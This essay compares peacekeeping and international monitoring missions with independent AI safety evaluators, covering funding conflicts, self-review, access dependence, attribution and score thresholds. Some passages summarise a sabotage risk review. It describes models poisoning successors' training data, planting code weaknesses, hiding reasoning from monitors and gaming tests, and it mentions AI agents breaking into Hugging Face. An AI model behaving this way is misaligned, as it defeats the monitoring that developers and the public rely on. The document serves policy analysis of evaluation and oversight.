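Early UN peacekeepers hardly needed to distinguish neutrality from impartiality. They worked with the consent of all sides and used force only in self-defence. *Taking Sides in Peacekeeping* (Paddon Rhoads, 2016) describes traditional mandates as treating the parties as moral equals and avoiding blame and punishment. This approach suited a buffer force between two armies that had already stopped fighting.

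Treating all sides equally worked badly in the wars of the 1990s. After peacekeepers failed to stop mass killings in Rwanda and at Srebrenica, Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked a panel under Lakhdar Brahimi, a former Algerian foreign minister, to review the UN's peace operations. The Brahimi Report (2000) defined impartiality as adherence to the principles of the UN Charter and to a mandate rooted in them. The panel argued that if one side keeps a peace agreement and the other clearly violates it, treating them equally is ineffective at best and may amount to "complicity with evil".

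The UN's peacekeeping department turned this into doctrine in 2008, in a manual known as the Capstone Doctrine. The manual compared a peacekeeper to a good referee, who is impartial but penalises fouls. Peacekeepers were to be impartial in dealing with the parties but not neutral in carrying out their mandate. On this view, the monitors who towed away nine northern guns and one southern gun did nothing wrong if their mandate allowed it.

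A referee can penalise players because both teams accepted the rules before the match. Comparing peacekeepers to referees therefore works well when they enforce promises the warring sides have made to each other. But the doctrine also required peacekeepers not to condone breaches of the international norms the UN upholds, and some combatants may never have accepted the UN's reading of those norms.

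Paddon Rhoads built her critique on this difficulty. She calls impartiality a composite norm, one that bundles several principles that people can dispute separately. Her doctoral thesis, *Taking Sides* (Paddon 2013), distinguishes how a judge decides, which should be unbiased and well informed, from the basis for the decision. The UN had changed that basis. Peacekeepers used to claim authority from terms that all the parties had accepted, and now claimed it from human-rights norms on which the UN presumed a consensus.

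She found no such consensus. Some governments, often with colonial rule in mind, feared that coercive peacekeeping would erode their sovereignty. Others objected to hypocrisy and to the unequal sharing of the burden. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where she did her fieldwork, people often could not agree on who was a perpetrator and who was a victim. The force commander there, Lieutenant-General Babacar Gaye, said "We were impartial" after UN ground troops and attack helicopters raided a militia camp on 1 March 2005 and killed an estimated fifty rebels.

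Her diagnosis is more convincing than her remedy. She does not want the UN to drop human rights, and her thesis ends by recommending a more "practical and prudent" impartiality that is openly political. This recommendation would be little help to an officer who must decide quickly whether to defend a village. Brahimi's panel was right that a force that treats attackers and villagers alike is also making a choice.

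Paddon Rhoads's argument is stronger, though, for a body that only examines and reports, because such a body rarely faces an emergency that would excuse an undisclosed standard. It should be able to name the rule it applied and who accepted that rule. This will be awkward for AI auditors, because only the developer has accepted a safety framework like those in Illinois, and if the auditors apply a stricter standard, the developer can say they have sided with its critics.

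### The Red Cross's case for neutrality

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which visits prisoners and helps the wounded in war, has consistently kept to neutrality. Under the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement's Fundamental Principles of 1965, its members may not take sides in hostilities or engage in political, racial, religious or ideological controversies. The stated purpose is to keep "the confidence of all".

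The ICRC treats neutrality as a way of reaching people. A delegate who wants to visit prisoners on both sides of a war needs commanders on both sides to let her in repeatedly. If she publicly denounces one of them, she may not be allowed back, and the prisoners will suffer for it. So she raises abuses with the authorities in private. The ICRC reserves the right to speak publicly if serious violations continue and confidential talks have failed.

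The movement has a separate principle of impartiality, which requires it to prioritize help by need alone. If ninety of a hundred wounded soldiers come from one army, that army will receive most of the surgeons' time. The ICRC does not regard this as taking sides, since it would do the same for the other army.

Discretion can have serious consequences. In October 1942 the International Committee of the Red Cross considered a public appeal about the treatment of civilians in the war and decided against it, although its leaders already had information about the murder of Europe's Jews. It now describes its response to the Holocaust as the greatest failure in its history.

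An AI evaluator can borrow only part of this method. A prisoner may benefit from a confidential visit even if nobody else hears about it, but the public benefits from a confidential AI evaluation only if the developer acts on the findings, and the public cannot tell whether the developer has done so.

### Sri Lanka, 2006

Good conduct may also fail to protect a mission from the governments behind it. In February 2002 the government of Sri Lanka signed a Norwegian-brokered cease-fire with the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (the Tamil Tigers), who were fighting for a separate state. The agreement created the Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission, an unarmed body with staff from Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Iceland. Norway appointed its head.

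The monitors judged complaints against a text that both sides had signed, which gave them the kind of standard that Paddon Rhoads found missing in the Congo. They recorded more than 3,000 violations by the Tigers and over 300 by the government. A mission that cared only about looking neutral would have been tempted to even out those figures.

On 29 May 2006 the European Union put the Tigers on its list of terrorist organisations. The monitors had no part in the decision, but the Tigers demanded that those from EU states leave by 1 September, arguing that citizens of countries that had listed them as terrorists could not be neutral. Sweden, Denmark and Finland withdrew their people, who made up 37 of the mission's 57 monitors and included its head, the Swedish general Ulf Henricsson. The Norwegians and Icelanders carried on with a much smaller mission as the war resumed. In January 2008 the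 government ended the cease-fire, and the mission closed.

Given their record, the Tigers stood to gain from having fewer monitors, but their objection had some merit. EU governments adopt terrorist listings unanimously, so Sweden, Denmark and Finland could each have blocked this one. They also supplied the monitors and could recall them. Still, the EU had good reasons to list a group that used suicide bombers and child soldiers, and it could not reasonably let its terrorism policy depend on the staffing of a Nordic mission.

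Norway had anticipated the problem. It was not an EU member but had been aligning itself with the EU's terrorist list, and in January 2006 it stopped, partly to protect its work as a peace broker. That decision kept its monitors in Sri Lanka, but Norway gave up a means of putting pressure on the Tigers.

One event badly damaged the mission because most of its monitors came from states that shared a foreign policy. Drafters can reduce that risk by drawing staff from states that are unlikely to act together and by naming replacements in advance. They can also require contributing states to give notice before taking a public position on one of the parties, although few governments would agree to that.

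AI evaluators have contributors too, namely donors, parent companies and their staff's former employers. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP. Like the Tigers' complaint, this one concerns the examiners' connections, so METR could not answer it by producing a fair report.

### Payment

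METR accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. It has accepted free access to models and free computing credits, which are valuable because large tests use a lot of computing. Credits that an evaluator can spend only on testing the donor's model resemble the desk a company lends its financial auditor, while credits it can spend on its other research are closer to a donation. A mandate can make clear which kind an evaluator has received by requiring it to publish the credits' value and permitted uses.

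SecureBio has less strict rules. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it discloses the arrangement in every public report. It refuses funding that depends on results and gives developers no organisational or financial control over its work. These rules build on AEF-1, which SecureBio helped write as a member of an association called the AI Evaluator Forum. Evaluators have therefore set these rules for themselves, and readers have to trust them to follow the rules.

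More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on 18 September 2026 asking for stricter separation, with embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent" of frontier AI companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* attributes the letter to a group of evaluators. At a minimum, the signatories wanted the companies not to own or govern the evaluators or have other significant commercial business with them, and wanted evaluators to accept no reward that depends on their findings. A developer could still pay an evaluator a fixed fee under these terms.

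Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the same day. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI unit, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work.

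Anthropic does not own Accenture, and there is no sign that the fee depends on the findings, but the companies' other business together is a problem. In December 2025 they announced a joint business group of about 30,000 Accenture professionals trained to use Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches broad AI collaboration with Accenture* (2025). Anthropic also described a joint product for companies' chief information officers, built around its programming tool, Claude Code. If Faculty's evaluators found Claude unsafe for corporate use, they would damage something their parent company sells. It is hard to see how this arrangement meets the letter's condition on commercial business.

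Anthropic has been open about the direct funding and defends it as necessary because the work is urgent. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that in the long run Anthropic wants the money to come from pooled or state sources, as it had proposed in June. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the deal is non-exclusive, so Anthropic will bring in other evaluators and Accenture will work for other developers. An evaluator with several clients can more easily risk displeasing one of them.

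Accenture's independence from Anthropic depends less on the firm's size than on how much the people who sign the reports rely on Anthropic as a client. Accenture has annual revenue of nearly $70 billion, so even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of the total. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001, was also large. Enron's payments of about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of them for consulting, were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the Houston partners who looked after the account had far more at stake than the firm did.

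Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite Andersen as a warning and propose a pooled fund that would choose and pay the assessors. AI companies would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending at the time. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies after a set period.

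One model for independent inspection is Germany's TÜV system. It grew out of an association that more than twenty entrepreneurs founded to inspect steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. An industry can evidently pay for inspections that people trust if no single owner hires the inspector.

A pooled fund would remove much of the pressure on assessors that comes from being paid by their clients. At the suggested rate it would be small, since Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $200 million a year, four times the top of the range. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, convene the founding members and provide the first funding. The companies could still jointly pressure the fund if they all disliked the same assessor.

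### Checking one's own work

Andersen also had to judge accounts that its own advice had helped to shape. Accountants call this problem self-review, and it can arise without bad faith, because people who have recommended a solution tend to believe it works. After the scandal, the US Congress barred auditors from selling several kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

Goodfire's work at OpenAI could create a conflict of interest. Mother Jones reported that the laboratory says it will use its interpretability platform to monitor training runs, debug undesired behaviour and improve alignment. This could be very useful to OpenAI, but if Goodfire helps repair a model and is then asked whether the model is safe, it will be judging its own work.

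METR has a milder version of the problem. In 2023 it promoted responsible scaling policies, in which a developer says in advance which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. It now reviews Anthropic's claims about thresholds of this kind. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So METR's part in popularising such thresholds has not stopped it from questioning how a company applies them, but it might find it harder to conclude that the thresholds were a bad idea.

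A mandate can bar an evaluator from assessing any safeguard it designed or repaired in, say, the previous two years. A larger organisation could assign advising and assessing to different staff, but in a nonprofit with a few dozen researchers the same people may well do both.

### Hope of future access

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still has a reason to please it, because it wants to be given access again. The evaluator could replace a lost grant with money from another donor, but it can get access to OpenAI's unreleased models only from OpenAI. Paying evaluators from a pooled fund wouldn't change this, because a developer could still refuse to work with the evaluator the fund chose, or show it very little.

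Developers can also influence who examines them. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams. It may have sound security reasons, just as the Tamil Tigers had a reason for objecting to Swedish monitors, but such a veto lets the party under examination exclude examiners it dislikes. A mandate can limit the veto to stated security grounds and let someone outside the company hear appeals.

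Protecting trade secrets can also make evaluators less independent. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described proposals to stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Applying this rule to whole organisations would protect secrets but make each evaluator depend on a single company. Applying it only to individuals would do less harm, because an organisation could still place separate teams in several companies.

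Under another proposal, a laboratory's employees would observe the embedded teams at work. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in the outside testing of proprietary AI, argues that evaluators' independence and results are hard to trust if the evaluators themselves lack privacy. A developer that knows the questions in advance can prepare its model for them. SecureBio keeps some test tasks to itself for this reason, and checks whether models score differently on them than on tasks others may have seen.

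So far, dependence on access has not softened every finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, despite Amodei's call for a slowdown. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

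Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR had "complete independence" to form its conclusions and that many of them matched his own. Independence will be harder to maintain when an evaluator reaches a conclusion that the developer thinks is wrong and expects to be damaging. It would be easier to maintain if the evaluator were appointed for several years and the developer could not end the appointment early because of a finding.

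### Shared outlook

Evaluators and developers often belong to the same small community. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some assessors will be former employees of AI companies who still hold shares they cannot yet sell, and that others may later take jobs at companies they have assessed. A mandate can deal with shares and job offers, but it can do little about friendships, or about the two sides having read the same books and worrying about the same things.

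A shared outlook need not make an evaluator lenient. Researchers who fear an AI catastrophe may judge signs of one more harshly than an ordinary auditor would, but they may be slower to notice risks that their circle rarely discusses. They may also share an assumption with the industry without recognizing it. According to the forum essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, METR's stated mission includes assessing catastrophic risks and enabling good decisions about AI development. METR leaves open whether development should continue, as anyone who believes companies should stop building these systems will notice.

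Accenture may do better here than the nonprofits, because most of its people come from outside the AI safety community and have no stake in its theories. They have a commercial outlook instead, and Anthropic said it chose Accenture partly because they understand how businesses use AI. A developer can reduce the risk by appointing evaluators who disagree about what is dangerous and letting them see one another's reasoning. OpenAI has made a start by appointing four organisations, but all four are AI safety research laboratories.

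### When strict separation leaves nobody competent

Defenders of looser rules reply that expertise is too scarce for strict ones. According to figures from the film *The AI Doc*, repeated by Tom's Guide, more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 focus on its safety. Such counts depend on who qualifies, but evaluators are few, and many have worked at AI companies. If a mandate excluded everyone who had worked in the industry, held shares in it or had a close friend there, the remaining candidates might not recognise a badly designed test.

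Freedman (2026) argues in *Fortune* that other high-stakes industries have independent institutions so that public safety doesn't rest on voluntary disclosure. He is right that AI should eventually have them too. But a new institution would at first have to hire from the same few hundred people, and it could not wait for a generation of specialists with no ties.

A shortage of qualified evaluators justifies some ties to AI companies more than others. Someone who spent four years at OpenAI knows things about its training methods that an evaluator needs and can hardly learn elsewhere. Her shares in the company add nothing to that knowledge, and she can sell them or stay out of assessments of OpenAI until she is able to. Accenture may learn how businesses use Claude by selling it, but it could learn that from its customers without earning anything from the product. If Faculty's specialists are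 among the few people able to do the work, Anthropic could contract with them through an entity that has no share in those sales. The $2 billion that the two companies expect to invest could also fund training for evaluators who work for neither of them.

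## Observing, verifying, attributing and enforcing

Qualified examiners with no conflicts of interest still need to know how far their authority extends. If a shell hits a pumping station that supplies water to both sides of a front line, monitors nearby could do anything from noting the time of the explosion to seizing the mortar. The table lists eight functions in order of how far each commits the monitors.

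| Function | What the monitors do | Evidence they need | Who is likely to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Watch and listen near the station | A view of the place, and permission to be there | Anyone who wants to move guns unseen |
| Record | Log an explosion at 10:45, three kilometres away | Time, place and method, so that others can check | Anyone who would rather have no record |
| Verify | Confirm a report that a shell hit the station | A visit, fragments, a second source | Whoever made a false claim or denied a true one |
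| Explain causes | Find that a mortar round from the north cut the power supply | Physical reconstruction and technical skill | Whoever made, ran or fired the equipment involved |
| Attribute | Name the northern army as the shooter | The firing point, who held it, and reasons to rule out others | The northern army and its allies |
| Judge against a standard | Find that the shot broke the cease-fire | An agreed rule, and any defence the shooter offers | The northern army, and anyone who disputes the rule |
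| Recommend | Advise both armies to pull their mortars back | Reason to think the remedy would work | Whoever would bear the cost |
| Enforce | Seize the mortar | Proof strong enough to justify the harm, and legal power | The army that loses it, perhaps by force |

A body can skip steps, as accident investigators do when they recommend safety measures without deciding who should pay damages. The order of the steps also doesn't reliably predict how angry people will be. In January 2017 Alexander Hug, deputy head of an international monitoring mission in Ukraine, said in public that he had seen Ukrainian forces setting up new positions near a water filter station outside Donetsk. He had only described what he saw, but the other army could use the description. A Ukrainian news site accused him of revealing the positions and perhaps provoking an attack, as Härtel, Pisarenko and Umland recount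 in *The OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* (2021).

### The OSCE mission in Ukraine

Hug worked for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 member states, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States, decide by consensus. They created the Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine on 21 March 2014, three days after Russia formally annexed Crimea, and the first monitors arrived within 24 hours. By 2019 the mission had about 1,300 staff, more than 740 of them monitors, and cost around €100 million a year.

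The states told the monitors to gather information on security, to "establish and report facts" about specific incidents, to monitor human rights and to facilitate dialogue. This list of tasks neither authorised them to name a culprit nor forbade it. The wording was deliberately loose. Ukraine, the United States, Canada and Russia each attached a statement of interpretation to the OSCE's *Permanent Council Decision No. 1117*, and the OSCE later credited "constructive diplomatic ambiguity" with making agreement possible.

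Then war broke out in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, between government forces and separatists led and armed by Russia. Under the Minsk agreements of September 2014 and February 2015, the mission took on monitoring a cease-fire and the withdrawal of heavy weapons. Friedrich and Mackiewicz explain in *Presence without Power* (2025) that the OSCE never updated the mandate, because it feared that its 57 states would not agree a second time. The negotiators at Minsk had also failed to define a cease-fire violation or the line between the two forces.

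The monitors wrote down what they saw and heard. In one OSCE daily report, a team in government-held Svitlodarsk counted 13 explosions overnight, two to five kilometres to the south-south-east, and assessed five as outgoing 120mm mortar rounds. The team did not say whose mortars they were. The mission logged about 401,000 cease-fire violations in 2017 and about 312,500 in 2018, and published the daily figures.

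The mission was judging as well as recording, because it had to decide what the cease-fire prohibited before it could call an explosion a violation. LB.ua (2017) reported Hug's view that "any return fire is still a fire", because the Minsk agreements made no exception for it. This was a sensible reading, though the two sides had not written it down. The mission would therefore say that a shot broke the cease-fire without saying who had broken it.

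It did sometimes name a side, however. In 2018 it recorded 3,818 cases of weapons in places where the withdrawal rules forbade them, and attributed 43% to government forces and 57% to the separatists. A howitzer behind one army's lines is much easier to attribute than an explosion heard in the dark.

The separatists' real share of the forbidden weapons may well have been higher than 57%, because the monitors could see more on the government side. Lamberto Zannier, then the OSCE's secretary general, complained that the separatists often admitted monitors only to areas that suited them, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE Secretary General accuses separatists of obstructing monitoring mission in Donbas*. The separatists also jammed the mission's drones and shot at them.

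### For and against naming the violator

The OSCE's *A Peaceful Presence*, a study of the mission's first five years, says the mission should provide every relevant fact it could establish but, to stay impartial, could not "ascribe responsibility" for particular incidents. This is a poor argument, because monitors who name whoever fired are still impartial if they apply the same standard of evidence to both armies. They do give up neutrality, since the army that fires more will look worse.

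One better argument for the practice is that the monitors often did not know who had started shooting. Hug said this was difficult to determine, and a team that hears an exchange of fire from several kilometres away can easily mistake the order of events. If a mission guesses wrong in public, its later reports will be harder to defend.

The monitors also needed commanders on both sides to keep talking to them, because they arranged local truces so that engineers could repair water, gas and power lines. From 2017 to 2019 they sent 6,700 patrols to support 278 repair projects. A commander whom the mission had accused by name might have been less willing to hold his fire during repairs. Härtel and colleagues think the monitors' presence most probably prevented some atrocities and escalation, though nobody can measure how much.

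Two weeks after a cease-fire deal in Minsk, the spokesman for the OSCE monitoring mission in Ukraine, Michael Bociurkiw, was already defending it against the charge that it did not attribute enough blame, as d'Urso reported in *The OSCE Monitoring Mission in Ukraine remains focused, despite criticism*. Some OSCE states pressed the mission to say who was firing. Others read its reports and assigned blame themselves, so the mission's restraint left attribution to governments with a stake in the answer.

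An organisation that declines on principle to say who did something can also appear to have cleared the accused, and it will have trouble explaining that it has not. In 2018 *Foreign Policy* quoted Hug as saying that the OSCE had not seen direct evidence of Russian involvement in eastern Ukraine. The magazine later removed the remark and noted that it did not convey his intended view.

Friedrich and Mackiewicz make the strongest case for attribution. A former member of the mission told them that the number of recorded violations made no difference without political follow-up, and the Minsk agreements contained no penalty for breaking the cease-fire. They argue that naming the violator would at least have been a consequence and might have forced some accountability on Russia. They accept that it would probably have made the mission's work harder.

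But the same lack of penalties weakens their argument. Western governments had satellites and intelligence services, and the European Union had imposed economic sanctions on Russia in the summer of 2014 without waiting for the monitors. Naming the side that fired in a daily report would probably have changed little in Moscow. By refusing to attribute fire in any case, the mission gave up useful findings along with doubtful ones. It could reasonably have attributed fire in the minority of cases where it had drone footage or a well-documented crater, and said how confident it was.

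The monitors never came close to getting enforcement powers. Kyiv wanted a mandate that would let them intervene, but Russia opposed it. The OSCE's 1992 peacekeeping rules also excluded enforcement and required a durable cease-fire before any deployment. Kemp (2016), in *OSCE Peace Operations*, points out the paradox that unarmed civilians were working where the organisation could not have sent armed peacekeepers. A former leader of the mission suggested to Friedrich and Mackiewicz that a gun would be of little use to a monitor facing artillery.

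### How the mission ended

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the mission hurriedly evacuated its international staff. On 31 March Russia blocked the extension of the mission's mandate (Wittkowsky, *Preparing for Future OSCE Missions*, 2022). At the end of April the OSCE announced that it would close the mission (Interfax-Ukraine, *OSCE decides to shut down Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine*, 2022). By then, several of the mission's Ukrainian employees were in detention in Russian-occupied areas, and another had died when Russian forces shelled Kharkiv.

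Not naming Russia may have helped the mission last eight years, but it did not protect the mission once Russia no longer wanted it. The mandate needed regular renewal, and Russia could have blocked any renewal, as it did in 2022. Russia let the mission continue through more than a million recorded violations, so its diplomats evidently found the reports tolerable. I doubt they would have tolerated reports that named Russian-led units, though we cannot know.

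The monitors left the question of blame to others in one major case, the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, with better results. A missile brought down the plane over separatist territory on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The monitors reported from the crash site and helped foreign experts reach it, but took no part in the investigation. A mission representative called this "a deliberate choice to leave the lead to the Dutch" in an interview published by Security and Human Rights Monitor (2022).

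In October 2015 the Dutch Safety Board concluded that a Buk missile had destroyed Flight MH17, launched from within an area of about 320 square kilometres in eastern Ukraine. It left finding the exact launch site to criminal investigators, whose job it was. A team from five countries traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade in 2018, and in November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in absentia of murder. Russia rejected these findings, but the monitors had kept working in the Donbas for years while others established who was responsible.

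### Whether and who in Syria

Governments deliberately divided these functions for chemical attacks in Syria. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans such weapons. In April 2014, after reports of chlorine attacks, its director-general set up a Fact-Finding Mission with a mandate to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria, but not to identify who had used them.

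United Nations investigators were also barred from assigning blame in 2013, after rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. They confirmed the use of sarin and published the directions from which two of the rockets had come. Human Rights Watch and the *New York Times* plotted those directions on a map and found that the lines met at a Syrian military base more than nine kilometres away. Later estimates gave the larger rocket a range of only about two kilometres, too short for it to have come from that base. The estimates invalidated a widely published argument for the Syrian army's guilt, though they did not clear the army. Investigators who may not assign blame can still publish data that others will use to assign it, and those others may have less expertise in rockets.

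In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's vote, created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, which could name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It could take up only cases in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons had been used, or probably had been. In 2016 the Mechanism blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for a mustard gas attack. On 26 October 2017 it blamed the Syrian government for releasing sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April.

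Russia had vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate two days before that last report. It vetoed two more extensions in November, and the mechanism closed. Russian diplomats complained, correctly, that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun. The investigators had judged the trip too dangerous and thought they had enough evidence without it. A visit would have strengthened their report, but Russia cast its first veto before seeing it.

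Separating the functions protected the Fact-Finding Mission. Its authority came from the OPCW, so Russia could not veto it, and it kept working after the mechanism closed. In April 2018 it sent a team to Douma, near Damascus, where an attack had killed dozens of people. In March 2019 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon there.

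By then the OPCW had gained its own power to attribute attacks. On 27 June 2018 its member states voted 82 to 24, more than the required two-thirds of votes cast, to have the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In January 2023 the new Investigation and Identification Team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on Douma, killing 43 people whom it could name. Bashar al-Assad's government refused to deal with this team but continued to receive the Fact-Finding Mission.

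The voting rules mattered as much as the division of labour. One state could end attribution in the Security Council, while a third of the votes could have stopped it at the OPCW and any of the 57 states could have stopped it in the OSCE. Drafters who want a body to survive its first unwelcome finding should check who can vote to end it.

The separation did much less to protect the Fact-Finding Mission from accusations of bias. The trouble arose in explaining causes, the step between establishing whether an attack happened and who was responsible. At Douma the inspectors found one yellow gas cylinder on a roof and another on a bed. If the cylinders had fallen from the air, the government was responsible, because the rebels had no aircraft. If someone had carried them in, the rebels might have staged the attack. In a leaked assessment, an OPCW engineer favoured the second explanation, and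 Russia and Syria used it to attack the whole inquiry. The OPCW stood by its findings and treated the leak as a breach of confidentiality.

The inspectors at Douma had no mandate to say who had carried out the attack, but they could hardly describe the holes in the ceiling without implying an answer. When only one party had the means to carry out an attack, a mandate that forbids inspectors to name the attacker cannot stop readers from working out who it was.

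### Explaining a crash without assigning liability

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents and many other transport accidents. It determines the "probable cause" and recommends ways to prevent a repeat, but it does not decide who is legally liable. Its function is therefore narrow, but it has wide access to evidence because it can issue subpoenas.

Congress protected this arrangement in Section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the United States Code, which bars the use of any part of a board report on an accident in a lawsuit for damages arising from that accident. The rule covers the report that gives the board's conclusions on cause. The board's regulations distinguish it from the investigators' factual reports, which litigants may use. Board staff may testify about the facts they found but may not give opinions on the cause. An airline can therefore explain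 a mistake to the board without a jury being shown an official finding that the mistake caused the crash.

The arrangement matters because the board relies on the companies involved. It invites manufacturers and operators to join an investigation as "parties", which contribute technical knowledge, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers. Parties must not release information from the investigation on their own, and in April 2018 the board removed Tesla from an inquiry for doing so. The inquiry concerned a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in which a driver's Tesla hit a highway barrier while its Autopilot driver-assistance system was steering.

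In 2020 the board found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, and that the driver had failed to respond, probably because a game on his phone had distracted him. It added that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers had contributed to the crash. These findings suggested that the blame was shared, but they did not determine who should pay. The driver's family sued Tesla, and the company settled in April 2024, just before the trial was due to start.

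Keeping blame out of the report also limits what the board can achieve. It cannot order a carmaker to change anything. In 2017 it sent recommendations on driver-assistance systems to six manufacturers, and by the time of the 2020 findings only Tesla had not formally replied. The board could point this out publicly but do little else.

A body that investigated AI incidents on this model would need a similar rule of evidence. A contract with a developer can't create one, because two companies cannot bind a court or an injured third party. California did the opposite in SB 813, which makes certain audits relevant evidence in lawsuits. That gives developers a reason to be careful about what they tell the auditor, since a frank admission may end up in a report that a plaintiff can use.

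### Reviewing a case or building one

AI evaluators often perform several of these functions in a single document. One example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or planting weaknesses in code.

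METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about how it had trained the models, and this verification led to at least one correction. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. But METR managed to interview only one employee to cross-check the answers, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used for each model.

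METR then graded each claim for rigour and for the adequacy of the information behind it. It found no "critical" flaws, meaning ones likely to affect the report's main conclusion. An early draft of its review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was that Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal by something like instinct, without writing its reasoning down where a monitor could read it, but METR still agreed that the risk was low. Its recommendations included removing discussions of scheming from the training data.

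METR distinguishes this kind of review from an assessment in which it would build its own case for risk or safety. A reviewer only has to look for gaps in the developer's argument, whereas an assessor has to decide which dangers to consider, gather evidence on each and defend an overall conclusion. An assessment therefore takes more access and time. It also commits the assessor further, because a developer can fix and republish a faulty argument but cannot so easily answer an outsider's finding that its model is dangerous.

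A reviewer is therefore less likely to cause a rupture, but its review depends on what the developer chose to argue. METR did check whether the nine pathways together covered the risk of sabotage, and agreed that they did, but it acknowledged that some of its conclusions relied on good-faith answers. The *Frontier Risk Report* of 2026 was closer to an independent assessment, because METR itself framed the question of rogue deployments and answered it for the industry.

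Attribution is also harder than it looks in this field. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people could identify the agents and still disagree about whether the training, the test design or the monitoring was at fault. An investigator may find several causes and leave others to argue about who was responsible, as with the car in Mountain View.

### When a score triggers a decision

Deciding whether to release or withhold a model is a form of enforcement, near the end of the scale. An evaluator without legal powers cannot make that decision. But a developer may promise in advance to withhold a model, or add safeguards, if it reaches a certain score on a test of a dangerous skill. The score the evaluator reports can then block the release.

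Suppose a developer agrees not to release a model if it solves 25 or more of 50 hacking tasks. The model has a 30% chance of solving any task on a given attempt, and the attempts are independent. If the evaluator allows one attempt at each task, the model's expected score is 15. With *k* attempts, the chance of solving a task at least once is 1 − 0.7^*k*, so the expected score is 25.5 with two attempts and about 33 with three. Whether the model's expected score reaches the threshold therefore depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows.

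Real evaluators also face this choice. METR thought it plausible that Opus 4, if run with costly supporting software, could reliably complete software tasks that take a person an hour. One example of such software is a system that takes a vote among 1,000 of the model's answers. METR did not think this made the model a sabotage risk, partly because the method was so impractical. But if there had been a fixed threshold for hour-long tasks, someone would have had to decide whether success by this method counted.

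An evaluator that follows a procedure with the tasks and number of attempts fixed beforehand only observes and records. The developer made the release decision when it wrote the threshold. If the evaluator knows the threshold and can still choose the number of attempts, it is helping to decide whether the model is released, even if it never mentions release. The Fact-Finding Mission in Syria was in a similar position. The Joint Investigative Mechanism could act only on attacks that the mission had found to be certain or likely, so when the mission judged what counted as likely, it also decided whether anyone would look for the culprit.

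Fixing everything in advance can lead the evaluator to understate the danger. Halfway through the work, a tester may discover a way of prompting the model that doubles its score, and attackers could discover it too, but a fixed procedure would exclude the new result. The evaluator could instead report the score for one attempt, two attempts and so on, and let the developer say which score its threshold refers to. This keeps the evaluator further from the decision, but it lets the developer choose the most convenient score after seeing them all, unless it has already committed to one.

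A score close to the threshold will lead to disputes under either method. If the model solves 26 tasks, the developer has good reason to dispute two of them, and if it solves 24, critics will ask about the tasks it nearly finished. The evaluator will then have to defend its marking task by task to people who care much more about whether the model is released than about the marking.

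## How monitoring missions became parties

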